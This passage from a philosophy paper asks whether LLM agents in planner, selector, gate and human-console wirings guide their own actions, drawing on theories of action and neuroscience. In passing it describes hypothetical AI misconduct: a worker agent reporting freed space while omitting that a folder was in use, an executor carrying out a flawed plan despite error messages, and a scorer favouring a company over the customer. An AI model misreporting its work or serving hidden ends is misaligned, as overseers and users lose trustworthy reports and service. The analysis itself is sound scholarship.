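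Still, the three functions can be used to compare the wirings. In wiring A, the scaffold stores earlier results, but the model decides when to change tasks and which results to act on, so most of the coordination happens in the model. In LangChain's version of wiring B, the planner sets the goal, a short program moves the run to the next step, and the executor keeps track of what matters within that step. No single component coordinates all three functions. An orchestrator that reads its workers' reports and reassigns their tasks does coordinate them, and on Buehler's conjecture it would be the best candidate for the source of the agent's own guidance. The agent's control would then reside in a separate planner, which is nearly the opposite of the removal argument's conclusion.

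The gate in wiring D inhibits responses, which is one of the executive functions. But a primate's executive system inhibits a response because that response interferes with what the animal is trying to do. The gate applies its rule regardless of the task, so it resembles a reflex more than self-restraint.

Buehler's conjecture builds on work by Tyler Burge, who argued in 2009 that a primitive kind of agency requires no mind. Burge counts even the coordinated swimming of a single-celled paramecium as something the organism does. To qualify, behaviour must be the whole organism's and must come from its central capacities for behaviour, not merely from one of its subsystems. This condition distinguishes the spider's walk from the dilating pupil without crediting the spider with reasons. It helps less with borderline cases, because "whole" and "central" are nearly as hard to define as "the agent's".

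Burge's answer is also hard to apply to software. An organism's parts work together to keep it alive, which gives some basis for saying where the organism ends. Software has no comparable boundary, so Burge's answer doesn't settle whether the planner in wiring B is part of the individual or part of its surroundings.

*Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, a dissertation on the disappearing-agent problem, extends a similar idea to robots and teams. On this view, a movement is the agent's own if it comes from a part whose function is to contribute to the agent's purpose. In wirings A and B, this would probably make the deletion the whole system's action. In wiring D, whether the gate's substitute action belongs to the agent would depend on why the gate exists. It does if the gate is there to help this agent manage disks well, but if the gate is there to protect the second disk from the agent,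 the substitute is more like a restraint on the agent.

### Success across circumstances

Joshua Shepherd's account of control allows degrees, whereas guidance as Frankfurt described it is either present or absent. According to *Joint Guidance*, a paper on acting together, Shepherd holds that control involves producing behaviour that sufficiently matches a plan, by a causal route that is reliable in the circumstances. Because a single success could be luck, the same kind of process must keep producing a match when the circumstances vary.

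Suppose an engineer runs wirings A and B on 100 disks with different folder contents, aiming to free space without losing anything the user needs. Suppose also that the loop in wiring A succeeds on 90 disks, because the model can look inside a folder before deleting it, and that wiring B succeeds on 70, because its planner wrote the list for a typical disk. Both have some control, but wiring A has more. If the engineer measures only whether the executor completed the listed steps, the executor in wiring B might succeed on 99 disks. It would have excellent control over carrying out the list but much less over achieving what the user wanted.

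The result also depends on the choice of disks. If all 100 resembled the one the planner planned for, the two wirings might score the same. Shepherd's account therefore requires a principled way to choose the circumstances. For software that acts on many people's machines, the obvious choice is the range of machines it will be used on.

A selector can raise control in this sense. SayCan's estimates of success did so for the robot as a whole, even though they sometimes overrode the language model. A gate could raise or lower control. The gate in wiring D might save more files than it loses by keeping the agent off a fragile disk, but it might also turn a harmless mistake into a serious one if its substitutes are arbitrary.

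Shepherd's account isn't enough on its own to determine who or what has the control. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in all sorts of weather. To say that an executor controls its steps, we also have to say that the plan they match is its own. In wiring B the plan came from elsewhere, but people constantly act on plans that somebody else made. A cook who follows a colleague's recipe is still cooking, and she has more control over the dish if she can tell when the recipe is about to ruin it.

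### An executor that never departs from its plan

An executor might be able to refuse or alter any step, unlike LangChain's first one, yet never do so in a thousand runs. It would then resemble the coasting driver, who could brake but doesn't. Whether it guides its steps as the driver guides her car depends on what it means to say that it could refuse or alter them.

Frankfurt's driver was both in a position to intervene and prepared to. An executor with access to the disk and a way of sending the plan back is also in a position to intervene, but whether it is prepared to depends on what it would do if the plan went wrong. If the plan is to delete a folder that turns out to contain last week's work, one executor might stop, while another might delete the folder anyway, much as BEAGLE's Executor follows a flawed directive with the error messages in view. Both would have perfect records of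 compliance if every earlier plan had been sound, but only the first guides its steps towards what the user wanted. An engineer could tell them apart by giving both a faulty plan.

Even the second executor does some guiding. If the delete command failed because the folder had moved, it might search for the new location and try again. That is a compensating adjustment aimed at completing the step. Whether the executor guides its steps therefore depends on which goal is meant. It may guide them toward completing the plan without guiding them toward the user's aim.

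*Agentially Controlled Action* argues, mainly with the example of breathing, that readiness to intervene isn't enough to make something an action. The brainstem normally regulates a person's breathing without her doing anything, but if she runs short of oxygen, she notices and breathes deeply on purpose. So she stands ready to intervene, just as the driver stands ready to brake. On Frankfurt's test, all her breathing would then be action, perhaps even while she is asleep, and hardly anyone accepts that.

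Di Nucci replied to this sort of case that people don't really have guidance over blinking or breathing, because nobody can avoid them for good. But posture doesn't seem to have this limit, since a determined person could go on controlling it deliberately, though they would be miserable. Patients with a fear of swallowing avoid it for long stretches. People can intervene in both processes, yet ordinary swallowing and the small adjustments that keep a person upright don't look like actions.

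The same paper gives a different account of the coasting driver, on which she is active because she watches the road and keeps judging that she doesn't need to brake. If she shut her eyes, or became absorbed in remembering an argument at work, she would no longer control the car, even with the brake still under her foot. On this view, control consists in small things the agent actually does during the movement, such as directing attention and deciding to carry on.

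The executor then has to check the results as they come in, and not merely be disposed to stop. A ReAct-style executor receives each result before it writes the next command, but it can receive a result without checking it. A model can have a warning in its context and still write the command it would have written without one. An executor that assesses each result against the user's aim and carries on is like the attentive driver, while one that runs through the list and would react only to a special alarm is closer to the sleeper who wakes when she can't breathe.

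The breathing objection is persuasive about people, so it seems wise to require actual checking as well as readiness. An executor that meets both conditions guides its steps even if it never changes one. It may guide only part of the task, because the planner still chose the goal of each step and the order of the steps.

### A gate that stands ready

The gate in wiring D can also operate without intervening, since most gates let most actions through. In a 1969 essay about responsibility, Frankfurt described a person who acts as such a gate. Black wants Jones to do something and watches him. If Jones is about to decide otherwise, Black will manipulate Jones's brain so that he does what Black wants. In the original story, Jones decides to do it on his own, and Black never intervenes.

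Di Nucci argues in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that if Black did intervene, Jones could no longer prevent, adjust or inhibit his behaviour, so on Frankfurt's own theory of guidance it wouldn't be Jones's action. It would be Black's, if anybody's. Likewise, when the gate replaces the model's command with a deletion, the model hasn't chosen the deletion and can't stop it, so it doesn't guide that step. Similarly, someone can hold her breath for a while, but eventually a reflex overrides her, and the breath that follows isn't her action.

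But a model can lose control of one step without losing control of the whole run. Di Nucci considers a milder version of Black, who grabs the steering wheel just long enough to make Jones take a certain exit and then lets him drive on. Similarly, the model in wiring D usually regains control after a substitution. If it detects that the folder is gone, it can look for a backup or tell the user. If the gate had only blocked the move and the model had then proposed the deletion itself, the model would have guided that step too, within narrower limits.

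When Black never intervenes, Jones plainly acts. Di Nucci suggests in a footnote that on the guidance theory Black takes part as well, because he could have corrected or stopped what Jones did. If so, two parties can guide the same behaviour at once, and premise 4 is false. Black also watches Jones throughout, just as the driver watches the road, which answers someone who might object that control requires actual activity and Black has done nothing. A gate likewise examines every command before letting it through, and it would be strange to conclude that the model stops guiding its steps whenever the gate finds nothing to correct.

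## When another agent or a machine completes the movement

In the original story Black never has to intervene, so it is easy to accept that Jones guides his own behaviour. The removal argument's fourth premise, that an agent does not guide what something else guides, is more plausible when the other party produces the movement. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1970s, mostly while trying to repair the causal theory of action.

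### The nervous climber

Davidson himself described the case that showed his theory needed repair. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he hasn't let go on purpose.

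Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, traces the steps in this case and in Frankfurt's spilled drink. The man's intention or desire makes him think about what he might do, the thought makes him nervous, and the nervousness moves his hand. Dorothy Mitchell's proposed repair was that the intention behind an action comes almost at the same moment as the movement, which leaves no time for nerves to intervene. John Bishop replied that an intention could still misfire at the last minute.

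Another repair requires the movement to be sensitive to the content of the intention, so that if the agent had intended something slightly different, the movement would have differed to match. A climber who lets go on purpose would have let the rope out slowly, or released one hand first, if he had intended to. The nervous climber's grip would have failed in the same way whatever he had in mind. An engineer can test software the same way by changing "delete the folder" in a plan to "delete the oldest files in the folder" and checking whether the commands change to match.

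### The neurophysiologist and the assistant

Christopher Peacocke argued in 1979 that a movement can be sensitive to a person's intention without being her action, if another person produces it. He imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from her brain and then stimulates the nerves to her muscles, so that her body does what she intended. Her arm rises because she intended to raise it, and if she had intended to raise it less far, the neurophysiologist would have produced a smaller movement. Peacocke denied that she raises her arm, because he thought that agents must originate their own actions. He proposed that the chain of causes from an intention to a movement must not run through another person's intentions.

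In a 1989 book, Bishop called causal chains that run through a second agent's intentional actions "heteromesial". He thought the first agent could still be acting in some such cases. In his example, a patient depends on a device outside her skull that carries signals from her brain to her muscles. Its wires break, and an assistant holds the ends together until someone can solder them. All her movements now depend on the assistant's deliberate action, but it seems natural to say that she is moving her own body.

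Reliability doesn't explain the difference. The neurophysiologist might change his mind, but the assistant might also let go of the wires. Peacocke also described a person who has, purely by luck, a substance in her brain that stops nerve signals from getting scrambled. As long as the substance is there, her movements are her own actions, however unlikely it was that she would have it.

Bishop's explanation was that the neurophysiologist decides how the patient's body moves, and would still do so even if he had a general policy of matching her intentions. Buckareff (2025) relies on this point in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. The assistant makes no such decisions and only keeps the path open.

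In *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Aguilar finds Peacocke's ban arbitrary. Causal theorists already accept causal chains that run through nerves, wires and people's actions, so they should be able to explain what is wrong with a chain that runs through someone else's intention. Aguilar also thinks the ban would exclude the assistant.

Magill disagrees about the assistant. The arm wouldn't rise unless the assistant intended to hold the wires, but the signal travels through the wires, not through that intention. The assistant could refuse to help on moral grounds, but many ordinary actions also depend on someone's willingness to help. In the neurophysiologist's case, the patient's signal stops at the neurophysiologist's intention, and he then sends his own signal.

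This distinction is persuasive and also applies to software. A program that forwards a delete command to the disk is like the wires. A model that reads "tidy up the old project" and works out its own commands is different, because the commands that reach the disk depend on how it interprets the request and what it decides to do. If such a model has intentions, they are part of the causal chain from the request to the deletion.

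Magill also considers someone who installs a switch in the patient's nerves and sometimes uses it to block a movement. The movements he allows are still the patient's own, just as a physically restrained person still acts when she moves in ways the restraints allow. A gate that can only block commands is like this switch, but one that substitutes its own command is closer to the neurophysiologist.

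### Bishop's feedback condition

Bishop wanted a rule that would admit the assistant and exclude the neurophysiologist without needing a ban. He started from the fact that most actions take time. While someone is raising her arm, her muscles and joints send back information about its position, and she uses this feedback to adjust the movement. The feedback can still reach the patient's brain when the assistant holds the wires, but when the neurophysiologist takes over, only he receives it.

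The resulting conditions, which *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* gives in full, are for a "basic" intentional action, meaning one that a person doesn't perform by doing something else first. Raising an arm is usually basic, while voting by raising it is not. Someone performs such an action exactly when both of these things are true:

1. The person has a basic intention to perform it.
2. That intention causes the person to behave in a way that includes whatever events or states make up the action, where
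   - the mechanism that leads from the intention to the behaviour is sensitive to the intention's content, and
   - if the mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to this person's central mental processes, if it returns to anyone's.

The first "if" in the last clause allows for actions, such as a deliberate blink, that are over too quickly for feedback to play a part. The second seems to allow for feedback that never reaches anyone's mind, as when the spinal cord makes an adjustment by itself. Bishop called the addition of the feedback clause the "Final Breakthrough" because he thought it completed the list of necessary and sufficient conditions.

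### Ways around the feedback condition

Aguilar's main objection is that the neurophysiologist could read the feedback signals from the patient's muscles and relay them to her brain. Bishop can't reply that feedback relayed by a person doesn't count, because he accepts an assistant who connects the patient's brain to her muscles by hand. If a person can be part of the path from brain to muscles, a person can also be part of the path back. The patient then seems to satisfy all of Bishop's conditions, although the neurophysiologist still decides how her arm moves.

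The relay now lets the patient get her movement corrected. If she feels her arm rising too fast, she can intend to slow it down, and the neurophysiologist will read the new intention and act on it. She is like a passenger directing a taxi driver. The passenger can see the road and ask for a turn in time, which gives her a good deal of influence over where the car goes, but the driver still controls the car. So receiving feedback isn't enough for direct control, even if the person can usually get a correction made.

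Aguilar adds that a neurophysiologist who relays signals in both directions starts to look like part of a larger agential system that includes the patient. Bishop can't easily deny this, because he understands agents as functional systems. If the larger system is the agent, the feedback reaches that agent whichever brain it goes to, and the neurophysiologist's contribution is no longer outside interference. Aguilar uses this possibility as an objection to Bishop, but he doesn't conclude that the patient acts, because he thinks strong intuitions count against that.

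If the larger-system idea is applied to software, it counts more against premise 3 of the removal argument than against premise 4. The planner would be part of the agent, so "something else" would no longer be guiding the steps.

Buckareff denies that a manipulator and a victim form one agent, because the pair doesn't pursue the victim's goals or goals that both have agreed on. The feedback ultimately returns to the manipulator, who uses it for his own ends. But if the neurophysiologist had pledged always to help the patient achieve her goals, he would be like a reliable prosthesis, and the two would share responsibility for what they did. If this is right, a diagram of who sends signals to whom can't show whether two parties form one agent, because the same diagram fits both the helper and the manipulator.

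Feedback can also mislead. In another of Aguilar's cases, a patient can see her own movements only through an arrangement of mirrors and fake images. She tries to control her body by what she sees, and it happens to move as she intended. Her intention caused the movement and the feedback went to her brain, but the match was an accident. Bishop could require the feedback to come from the movement itself, but Aguilar points out that this would raise problems from the theory of knowledge about when information really comes from its source. An AI agent that receives "deletion complete" from a faulty tool is in much the same position as this patient, even if the folder happens to be gone.

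Magill adds two cases in which the neurophysiologist does less. In one, he only starts the patient's movements and leaves the rest to her nervous system. She gets feedback in the normal way and can continue or stop, which gives some reason to count the movements as hers. In the other, he detects her intention to blink and triggers the nerve impulse. The blink doesn't need feedback, so the feedback condition can't exclude it, but he has taken direct control away from her just as he did when he raised her arm. A delete command also runs without feedback once issued, so it is more like the blink than the raised arm.

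Bishop's account also leaves open whether the intention that starts a movement is the same one that steers it. A single intention would have to last throughout the movement, while a series of intentions would have to work together and respond to feedback. In most language agents, what lasts is text, such as a plan, that the model rereads at each call.

### Whose mechanism is it?

Stout (2007), in *Two ways to understand causality in agency*, thinks the problem is picturing an action as a chain of events at all. Suppose the wind blows a window open, the window hits the button on a tumble dryer, and the dryer dries the washing. The wind caused the washing to become dry, but it didn't dry the washing. When wind does dry washing, there is a process in which the washing gets drier the longer and harder the wind blows. Stout argues that how a result comes about matters, and that adding more links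 to the chain doesn't capture this.

On Stout's account, an agent intentionally brings about an outcome if the outcome results from a mechanism that belongs to the agent and characteristically does whatever the goal requires. A person posting a letter walks to the postbox because that is the way to get the letter posted. If the way to get it posted were to hand it to a neighbour, the mechanism would lead her to do that instead.

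Stout applies this to a case from Robert Audi. Tom intends to look at his watch to cut a conversation short. Ann, who likes to think she is making people do things they would do anyway, presses some buttons that make Tom look at his watch just when and how he intended. Tom doesn't notice anything unusual. According to Stout, a goal-directed mechanism produced Tom's movement, so the case contains an intentional action, and the only question is whose it is. Stout thinks the mechanism was Ann's, even though Tom's body is part of it.

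With planners, it is better to ask whose mechanism is at work than whether the planner's involvement cancels the agent's action, because the first question allows for an answer other than "nobody's". But Stout doesn't provide a way to answer it. He says that a mechanism belongs to whoever "embodies" it but doesn't explain that term, so his account, like Frankfurt's, needs a way to tell which mechanisms are the agent's own.

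### Interfering with a decision

The neurophysiologist and Ann intervene after the other person has formed an intention, but a planner or selector can intervene before the agent has decided what to do. Buckareff argues that intervening this early can also stop someone from acting, using a case that the philosopher Derk Pereboom devised for the free will debate. A team of neuroscientists can control Professor Plum's brain remotely. Just before he starts deliberating about whether to kill Ms White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. This ensures that he decides to kill her, when he otherwise wouldn't have.

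Pereboom holds that Plum acts but is not free or morally responsible, and argues that people would be no more free or responsible in a world where earlier causes determined everything they did. Buckareff replies that Plum doesn't even make a decision. Peacocke's patient intends to move her arm, and Plum intends to make up his mind. In both cases, a second agent detects the intention and interferes with the person's nervous system to guarantee the outcome that the second agent wants. If the patient doesn't move her arm, by the same reasoning Plum doesn't make up his mind.

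The neurophysiologist wants what the patient wants, whereas the neuroscientists want something Plum hasn't yet settled on. Buckareff denies that this difference matters. Suppose Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist intervenes to make sure she gives to some famine charity. Their intentions differ, but the donation still comes about through the neuroscientist's intention.

On Buckareff's own theory, an exercise of agency must begin with the agent acquiring an intention in response to reasons, and the agent must then guide the process until it has carried out the intention. Plum meets the first condition, because no one helps him form the intention to make up his mind, but he fails the second, because the neuroscientists guide what follows. Buckareff compares their effect to that of an antidote, which turns a poisoning into a failed poisoning. It wouldn't help if the button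 made the decision more likely rather than certain, because the problem is the neuroscientists' control.

The second agent doesn't have to be present. A neurosurgeon might implant a device that carries out a person's intentions only when they match the neurosurgeon's. According to Buckareff, this device would undermine the person's agency just as the neurosurgeon would, because it implements its designer's intentions by proxy. By this reasoning, a rule-based gate that replaces an agent's commands would stand in for whoever wrote the rules. An implant that replaced damaged tissue and helped the person make their own decisions would be different, because it would function as part of them.

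Pereboom pointed out that passing influences don't normally stop people from acting. News that the home team has lost can make someone more selfish for a while, but that person still acts. Buckareff answers that nobody is using the news to produce a particular decision. But a friend who knows Plum well might mention the score because it will lead him to refuse a request for money, and Plum would still be the one who refuses. So a second agent's plan to produce a decision, even one that is certain to work, doesn't stop the decision from being Plum's. If something does, it must be the direct interference with his brain.

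Even then, if the neuroscientists press the button and go home, nobody is ready to correct Plum's deliberation, so they don't guide it in Frankfurt's sense. He weighs the considerations himself, though with a bias they gave him. Buckareff is more convincing about a version in which they stay connected and keep adjusting Plum's reasoning until he reaches the conclusion they want.

The appeal to proxies faces a problem in Pereboom's case of a machine that comes into existence by chance and does to Plum exactly what the neuroscientists did. The machine has no designer, so it isn't anyone's proxy. If Plum makes the decision in this case but not in the original one, the difference depends entirely on where the interference came from, since the same things happen in him both times. Buckareff could say that any outside power that takes over the process has the same effect, but then it no longer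 matters whether the device has a designer.

Magill suggests an intermediate verdict for a related case, in which a neuroscientist makes a woman act on a motive that her training and habits would have stopped her from acting on. What she does is not a spasm, and it may feel to her like acting, but it is disconnected from her character. Magill calls this "quasi-acting", which seems a fair description of Plum.

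Most planners don't interfere in this way. A planner that writes an instruction into an executor's prompt gives the executor something to respond to, so it is more like the friend with the football score than like the neuroscientists. Altering the numbers inside the executor's network while it is working would be closer to interference by electrode.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Tom notices nothing when Ann presses her buttons, so people can't always tell from their own experience whether they are acting. Magill divides the sense of control into an awareness of what one is doing and an awareness that one is succeeding. The second depends on whether feedback from the muscles matches the movement the brain has prepared. A skilled manipulator could produce that match, and the person would then feel in control when they weren't.

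Experiments have shown that movement and the sense of making it can each occur without the other. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the motor cortex of patients who were awake during surgery, and their hands moved, but the patients told him that he had done it. Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported in 2009 that stimulating another region, in the parietal lobe, gave patients an urge to move, and that stronger stimulation convinced them that they had moved, although their muscles had stayed still. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move, but they denied having moved.

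The psychologist T. I. Nielsen showed in 1963 that false visual feedback can have a similar effect. As Aguilar recounts, participants who saw someone else's hand moving in exact step with their own came to believe strongly that they were seeing and guiding their own hand.

Although Penfield's patients correctly said they hadn't moved their hands, Nielsen's participants were wrong about which hand they were guiding. A report of control is therefore weak evidence unless we also know how the movement came about. This also applies when a model describes a step as its own choice, because its prompt, like SayCan's, may not show when something has overruled it.

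Brain–computer interfaces, which turn signals from a user's brain into movements of a cursor or robotic arm, are a more everyday version of the neurophysiologist's case. The signals are noisy, so some interfaces add software that infers what the user is aiming for and helps to complete the movement. In 2025 Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues described an interface of this kind with "AI copilots". A participant with paralysis could use a robotic arm to move blocks only with a copilot's help.

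Like the neurophysiologist, a copilot reads an intention and produces a matching movement. But its purpose is to help the user do what they want, so on Buckareff's view it should count as a prosthesis rather than a manipulator. Peacocke's ban, taken literally, doesn't apply to it, because software isn't another person.

How much control the user has depends partly on whether she can correct the copilot after it guesses her goal. Suppose she wants the red block, but the copilot guesses the blue one and she sees the arm going the wrong way. If her brain signals can still pull the arm back, she guides it towards the red block, though the copilot handles much of the path. If the copilot stops responding to her signals once it has guessed, she can still see the error but can't correct it.

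As long as the copilot guesses correctly, these two designs produce the same movements and may well feel the same to the user. Only a deliberate error can distinguish them, as with the two executors that always comply.

### Where the feedback goes in wirings B and E

To apply Bishop's conditions to wiring B, we must first decide whether the planner or the executor is in the patient's position. If the plan is the intention, the planner is in the patient's position and the executor in the neurophysiologist's, because the executor reads the plan and works out the commands that will carry it out. In LangChain's first version, only the executor received the results, so under Bishop's conditions the deletion would not be the planner's own basic action.

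This is nearly the opposite of what would support the removal argument. Peacocke's case casts doubt on whether the patient acts, but not on whether the neurophysiologist does. So if the executor is the agent, the case gives no reason to deny that the executor deletes the folder. Peacocke's ban doesn't apply because the planner comes before the executor's intention, not between that intention and the command.

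Aguilar distinguishes the neurophysiologist's case from ordinary cases where one person's action leads another to act. When a manager asks an employee to shred files, the chain begins with the manager's action and ends with the employee's. If planners and executors can act at all, a planner that hands over a list is more like the manager than the neurophysiologist.

If the whole system is the agent, the feedback has to reach its central processes, and it isn't obvious which component contains them. In LangChain's first version, the results reached the system but not the component that could have changed the plan. An orchestrator that reads its workers' reports avoids this problem but is exposed to the problem with the mirrors, because a worker might report that it has freed the space and leave out that the folder was in use. An orchestrator that inspects the disk itself doesn't depend on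 the worker's report.

In wiring E, if the software only carries out what the person at the console enters, the person is the one who deletes the folder, and the software plays the same role as the assistant's wires. The results appear on the person's screen, and it doesn't matter whether the software keeps a record of them.

If a model proposes the steps and the person picks one, the model is in the patient's position. Its proposals affect the disk only if the person picks them. Some developers might show the results only to the person, so the model would make its next proposals without them. Others would copy the results into the model's context, and the model would then meet Bishop's feedback condition. But it could use the results only to make a different proposal, which the person might not pick. Even if the person always picked the model's top-ranked step, each decision would still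 be the person's, just as it would still be the neurophysiologist's if he had a policy of matching his patient's intentions.

The answer changes if the person can only press a stop button, and the model's commands run unless they do. The person is then like the intervener with the switch, and the commands that go through are the model's own. The two versions differ in whether a command needs the person's decision before it can run, not in where the feedback goes, since both can show the same results to the same person and model.

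## Whether picking among options is a form of control

A person who can type any command at a console controls what happens to the disk, whereas the scorer in wiring C can only pick one of the four steps the model has proposed. Under the removal argument's second premise, both guide the steps, so the premise holds for selectors only if picking among proposed steps is a way of guiding them.

### Acting as taking one path among many

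The philosopher Wayne Wu treats selection as central to action. In *Attention as Selection for Action*, he imagines someone who has a football and a basketball in front of her and can kick either ball with either leg. She has four possible kicks but can make only one at a time, and she does nothing unless something links one ball to one leg. Wu calls this the many-many problem because agents usually perceive or remember many things they could respond to and have many possible responses. In his account, to act is to solve this problem by coupling an input to a response.

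Picking alone doesn't make something an agent, since a machine that sorts gumballs by size also picks. In intentional action, the selection must also happen because of what the agent intends. A driver who means to turn left for milk but turns right towards home out of habit has taken a route she didn't intend. In *Experts and Deviants*, Wu compares intentions to the switches in a rail network. Intentions are standing states that make some actions more likely than others, so the agent doesn't need a separate act of selecting before she acts.

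Wu also considers a subsystem that selects the information a person needs to grasp a glass but is insulated from the person. She would then be "no longer in control and hence no longer acting". But people do grasp glasses, so Wu concludes that the real subsystems aren't insulated in this way. They are parts of the person, and their selecting can count as hers. For wiring C, this reasoning supports the removal argument if the scorer is outside the agent and undermines it if the scorer is inside, so the result again depends on premise 3. Wu's *Prècis of Movements of the Mind* includes the same condition when it defines a "bias" as an internal factor that prioritises one possible action over others.

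Wu's definition of control raises a different difficulty for the argument. An agent controls an action with respect to a particular feature if the action has that feature because the agent intended it to, by the right sort of causal route. A beginning violinist has to control her grip on the bow and the position of her finger as well as the note, while an expert controls the note and does most of the rest automatically. In wiring C, the scorer determines that the step is a deletion rather than a compression, and the model determines which folder the command names. If each has suitable aims, each could control a different feature of the same step, and premise 4 would be false.

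Critics doubt that selection can be so fundamental. Aaron Henry, in a reply to Wu also called *Attention as Selection for Action*, poses a dilemma. If selecting is an action, it requires an earlier selection, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the agent contributes nothing. Henry expects Wu to answer that selecting is a component of acting, and neither an action nor a reflex. If that is right, a scorer's picks could be part of what a larger system does even if the scorer isn't an agent.

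Antonia Peacocke raises a similar regress objection in *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024) and adds that some intentional actions are causally necessitated, so the agent has no alternatives to select from. Wu had already defended the general claim against other counterexamples in *Action always involves attention* (2019), but the précis offers the weaker claim that the actions that interest theorists arise from solving a selection problem. The weaker claim is enough for wiring C, where something has to pick one of four alternatives.

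### Who supplies the options

Even if acting involves selecting, the component that supplies the options might have more control than the one that picks. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that most experiments on decisions give people a set of options, whereas in everyday life people usually aren't given one. The scorer in wiring C is given its options, like the people in those experiments. If the best solution is to uninstall an unused program and the model doesn't propose it, the scorer can't pick it.

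Dennett, in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, models human decisions with the same division of labour. One process generates considerations, partly at random, and the person decides based on those. In his example, Jones has job offers from Chicago and Swarthmore. Six considerations occur to her, and she accepts Swarthmore. After she has phoned to accept, a seventh occurs to her, and she realises it would have made her choose Chicago. Her judgement worked as it should, but her decision depended on which considerations occurred to her in time.

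Dennett quotes the poet Paul Valéry, who drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Valéry wrote that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them, and that genius lies mostly in the choosing. This is plausible when the first produces many combinations, most of them worthless, but less so when there are four proposals, all reasonable.

A selector also has more control if it can send options back. A diner who must order from a short menu has some control over her dinner, but she has more if she can reject the whole menu and ask what else the kitchen can make. A selector that can reject every proposal and explain what was wrong with them comes close to generating the options itself. The evaluator in Anthropic's system for building software can send work back in this way, although it writes none of the code.

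Selecting can also change the options a selector has to choose from. Henry cites studies of cells in the visual system that respond to two objects at once. When the subject attends to one object in order to act on it, such a cell responds as if the other weren't there. Henry concludes that attention partly creates the input it was supposed to choose. Tree search is a little like this, since each round of selection shapes the next round of proposals.

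### Selection in the brain

People seem to have a selector of their own. On a widely held hypothesis, vertebrates select actions using the basal ganglia, which are groups of cells deep in the brain. *Striatal Neuropeptides Enhance Selection and Rejection of Sequential Actions* describes how the cortex and other regions send them "requests for action". The basal ganglia let through only one request at a time for any group of muscles, which settles conflicts between systems with different jobs, such as the feeding and defence systems discussed in *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape*. Li and Jin (2023) provide experimental support in *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, where they shifted which action mice chose by manipulating these circuits.

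The basal ganglia act as the selector in a proposer–selector design much like wiring C. When a woman reaches for her cup instead of scratching her nose, her basal ganglia have let one request through and held back the other, and nobody concludes that she has lost control. A separate selector therefore isn't enough to remove an agent's control.

The neuroscience is less settled than the comparison suggests. On a rival view, these circuits mainly set how vigorously an animal moves. *Identifying control ensembles for information processing within the cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic circuit* tries to reconcile this with the view that they select actions. *Turning decisions into actions* reports a proposal that actions compete in the motor areas of the cortex, while part of the basal ganglia supplies the urgency that forces a commitment. *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb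 kinematics in real time*, from March 2026, questions whether the output of the basal ganglia is a simple go or no-go signal. If these views are right, the brain's selector is less separate than a scorer on its own server, and the comparison with wiring C is less exact.

### When the selector serves other ends

The basal ganglia and the regions that send them candidate actions belong to one animal, and the same consequences shape both. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that the brain broadcasts signals, such as the difference between expected and actual reward, that adjust learning in many subsystems at once. If grabbing a hot pan hurts, the experience can change both how strongly the cortex signals for that action and how readily the basal ganglia let it through. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, the model usually gets no feedback on which of its answers the scorer ranked highest.

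The brain's selector also weighs how strongly other regions support each request. According to *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, one requirement for any good selection mechanism is that it should choose the most strongly supported competitor, other things being equal. SayCan meets this requirement because one of the two numbers it multiplies is the model's score for each option. A scorer that uses only the text of each proposal doesn't meet it, because it has no information about which proposal the model scored highest.

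The parallel can hold even when the selector is trained separately. In SayCan, engineers trained the network that estimated success apart from the language model, but both served the same end, doing what the user asked. Suppose instead that a company pays for its customers' storage and trains a scorer to keep disk use low. The language model proposes ways to free space without losing anything the customer needs, but the scorer gives the highest score to whichever proposal frees the most. When it picks the deletion, it serves the company's aim over the customer's.

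The human equivalent would be an implant in a woman's basal ganglia that favours any request leading towards a particular shop. Each request would still come from her own brain, and she might have some inclination to do each thing she did. But her route through town would now depend on what the shopkeeper wanted, and most people would probably say she had lost some control.

### How far a selector can shift behaviour

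A standard way to measure how far a selector changes what a model does is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Let p(y) be the probability that the model alone produces output y, and q(y) the probability that the model and selector together produce it. The divergence is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

summed over all outputs. It is zero if the selector changes nothing, and it grows as the combined system favours outputs that the model alone would rarely give. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. If the combined system picks one of two equally likely outputs every time, the divergence is one bit, or 0.69 nats.

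For best-of-n sampling, the divergence can't exceed ln n − (n−1)/n. With 16 samples, this limit is about 1.84 nats (2.65 bits). Researchers had often used the formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit.

Their proof arranges the outputs by score along a line from 0 to 1, lowest first, and gives each a length equal to its probability. Drawing an output from the model is then like picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n keeps the rightmost of n points. The chance that all n points fall to the left of position v is vⁿ, so the chosen point has density nvⁿ⁻¹. The divergence of this density from a uniform one is exactly ln n − (n−1)/n. Each output is a stretch of the line, and grouping points into stretches cannot increase the divergence, so this value is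 an upper bound for the outputs.

The proof assumes that the n samples are independent draws from the same model, that no two outputs have the same score, and that the number of possible outputs is finite. The true divergence can be far below the limit. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. Beirami and colleagues also found the formula loose when they asked a small Google model for the capital of France, a question that gives a scorer few different answers to choose from.

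If a gate blocks some proposals and the model draws again until one passes, the output distribution shifts by −ln w, where w is the share of proposals that pass. If 90% pass, the shift is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats. Each permitted output becomes about 11% more likely, and the blocked ones become impossible.

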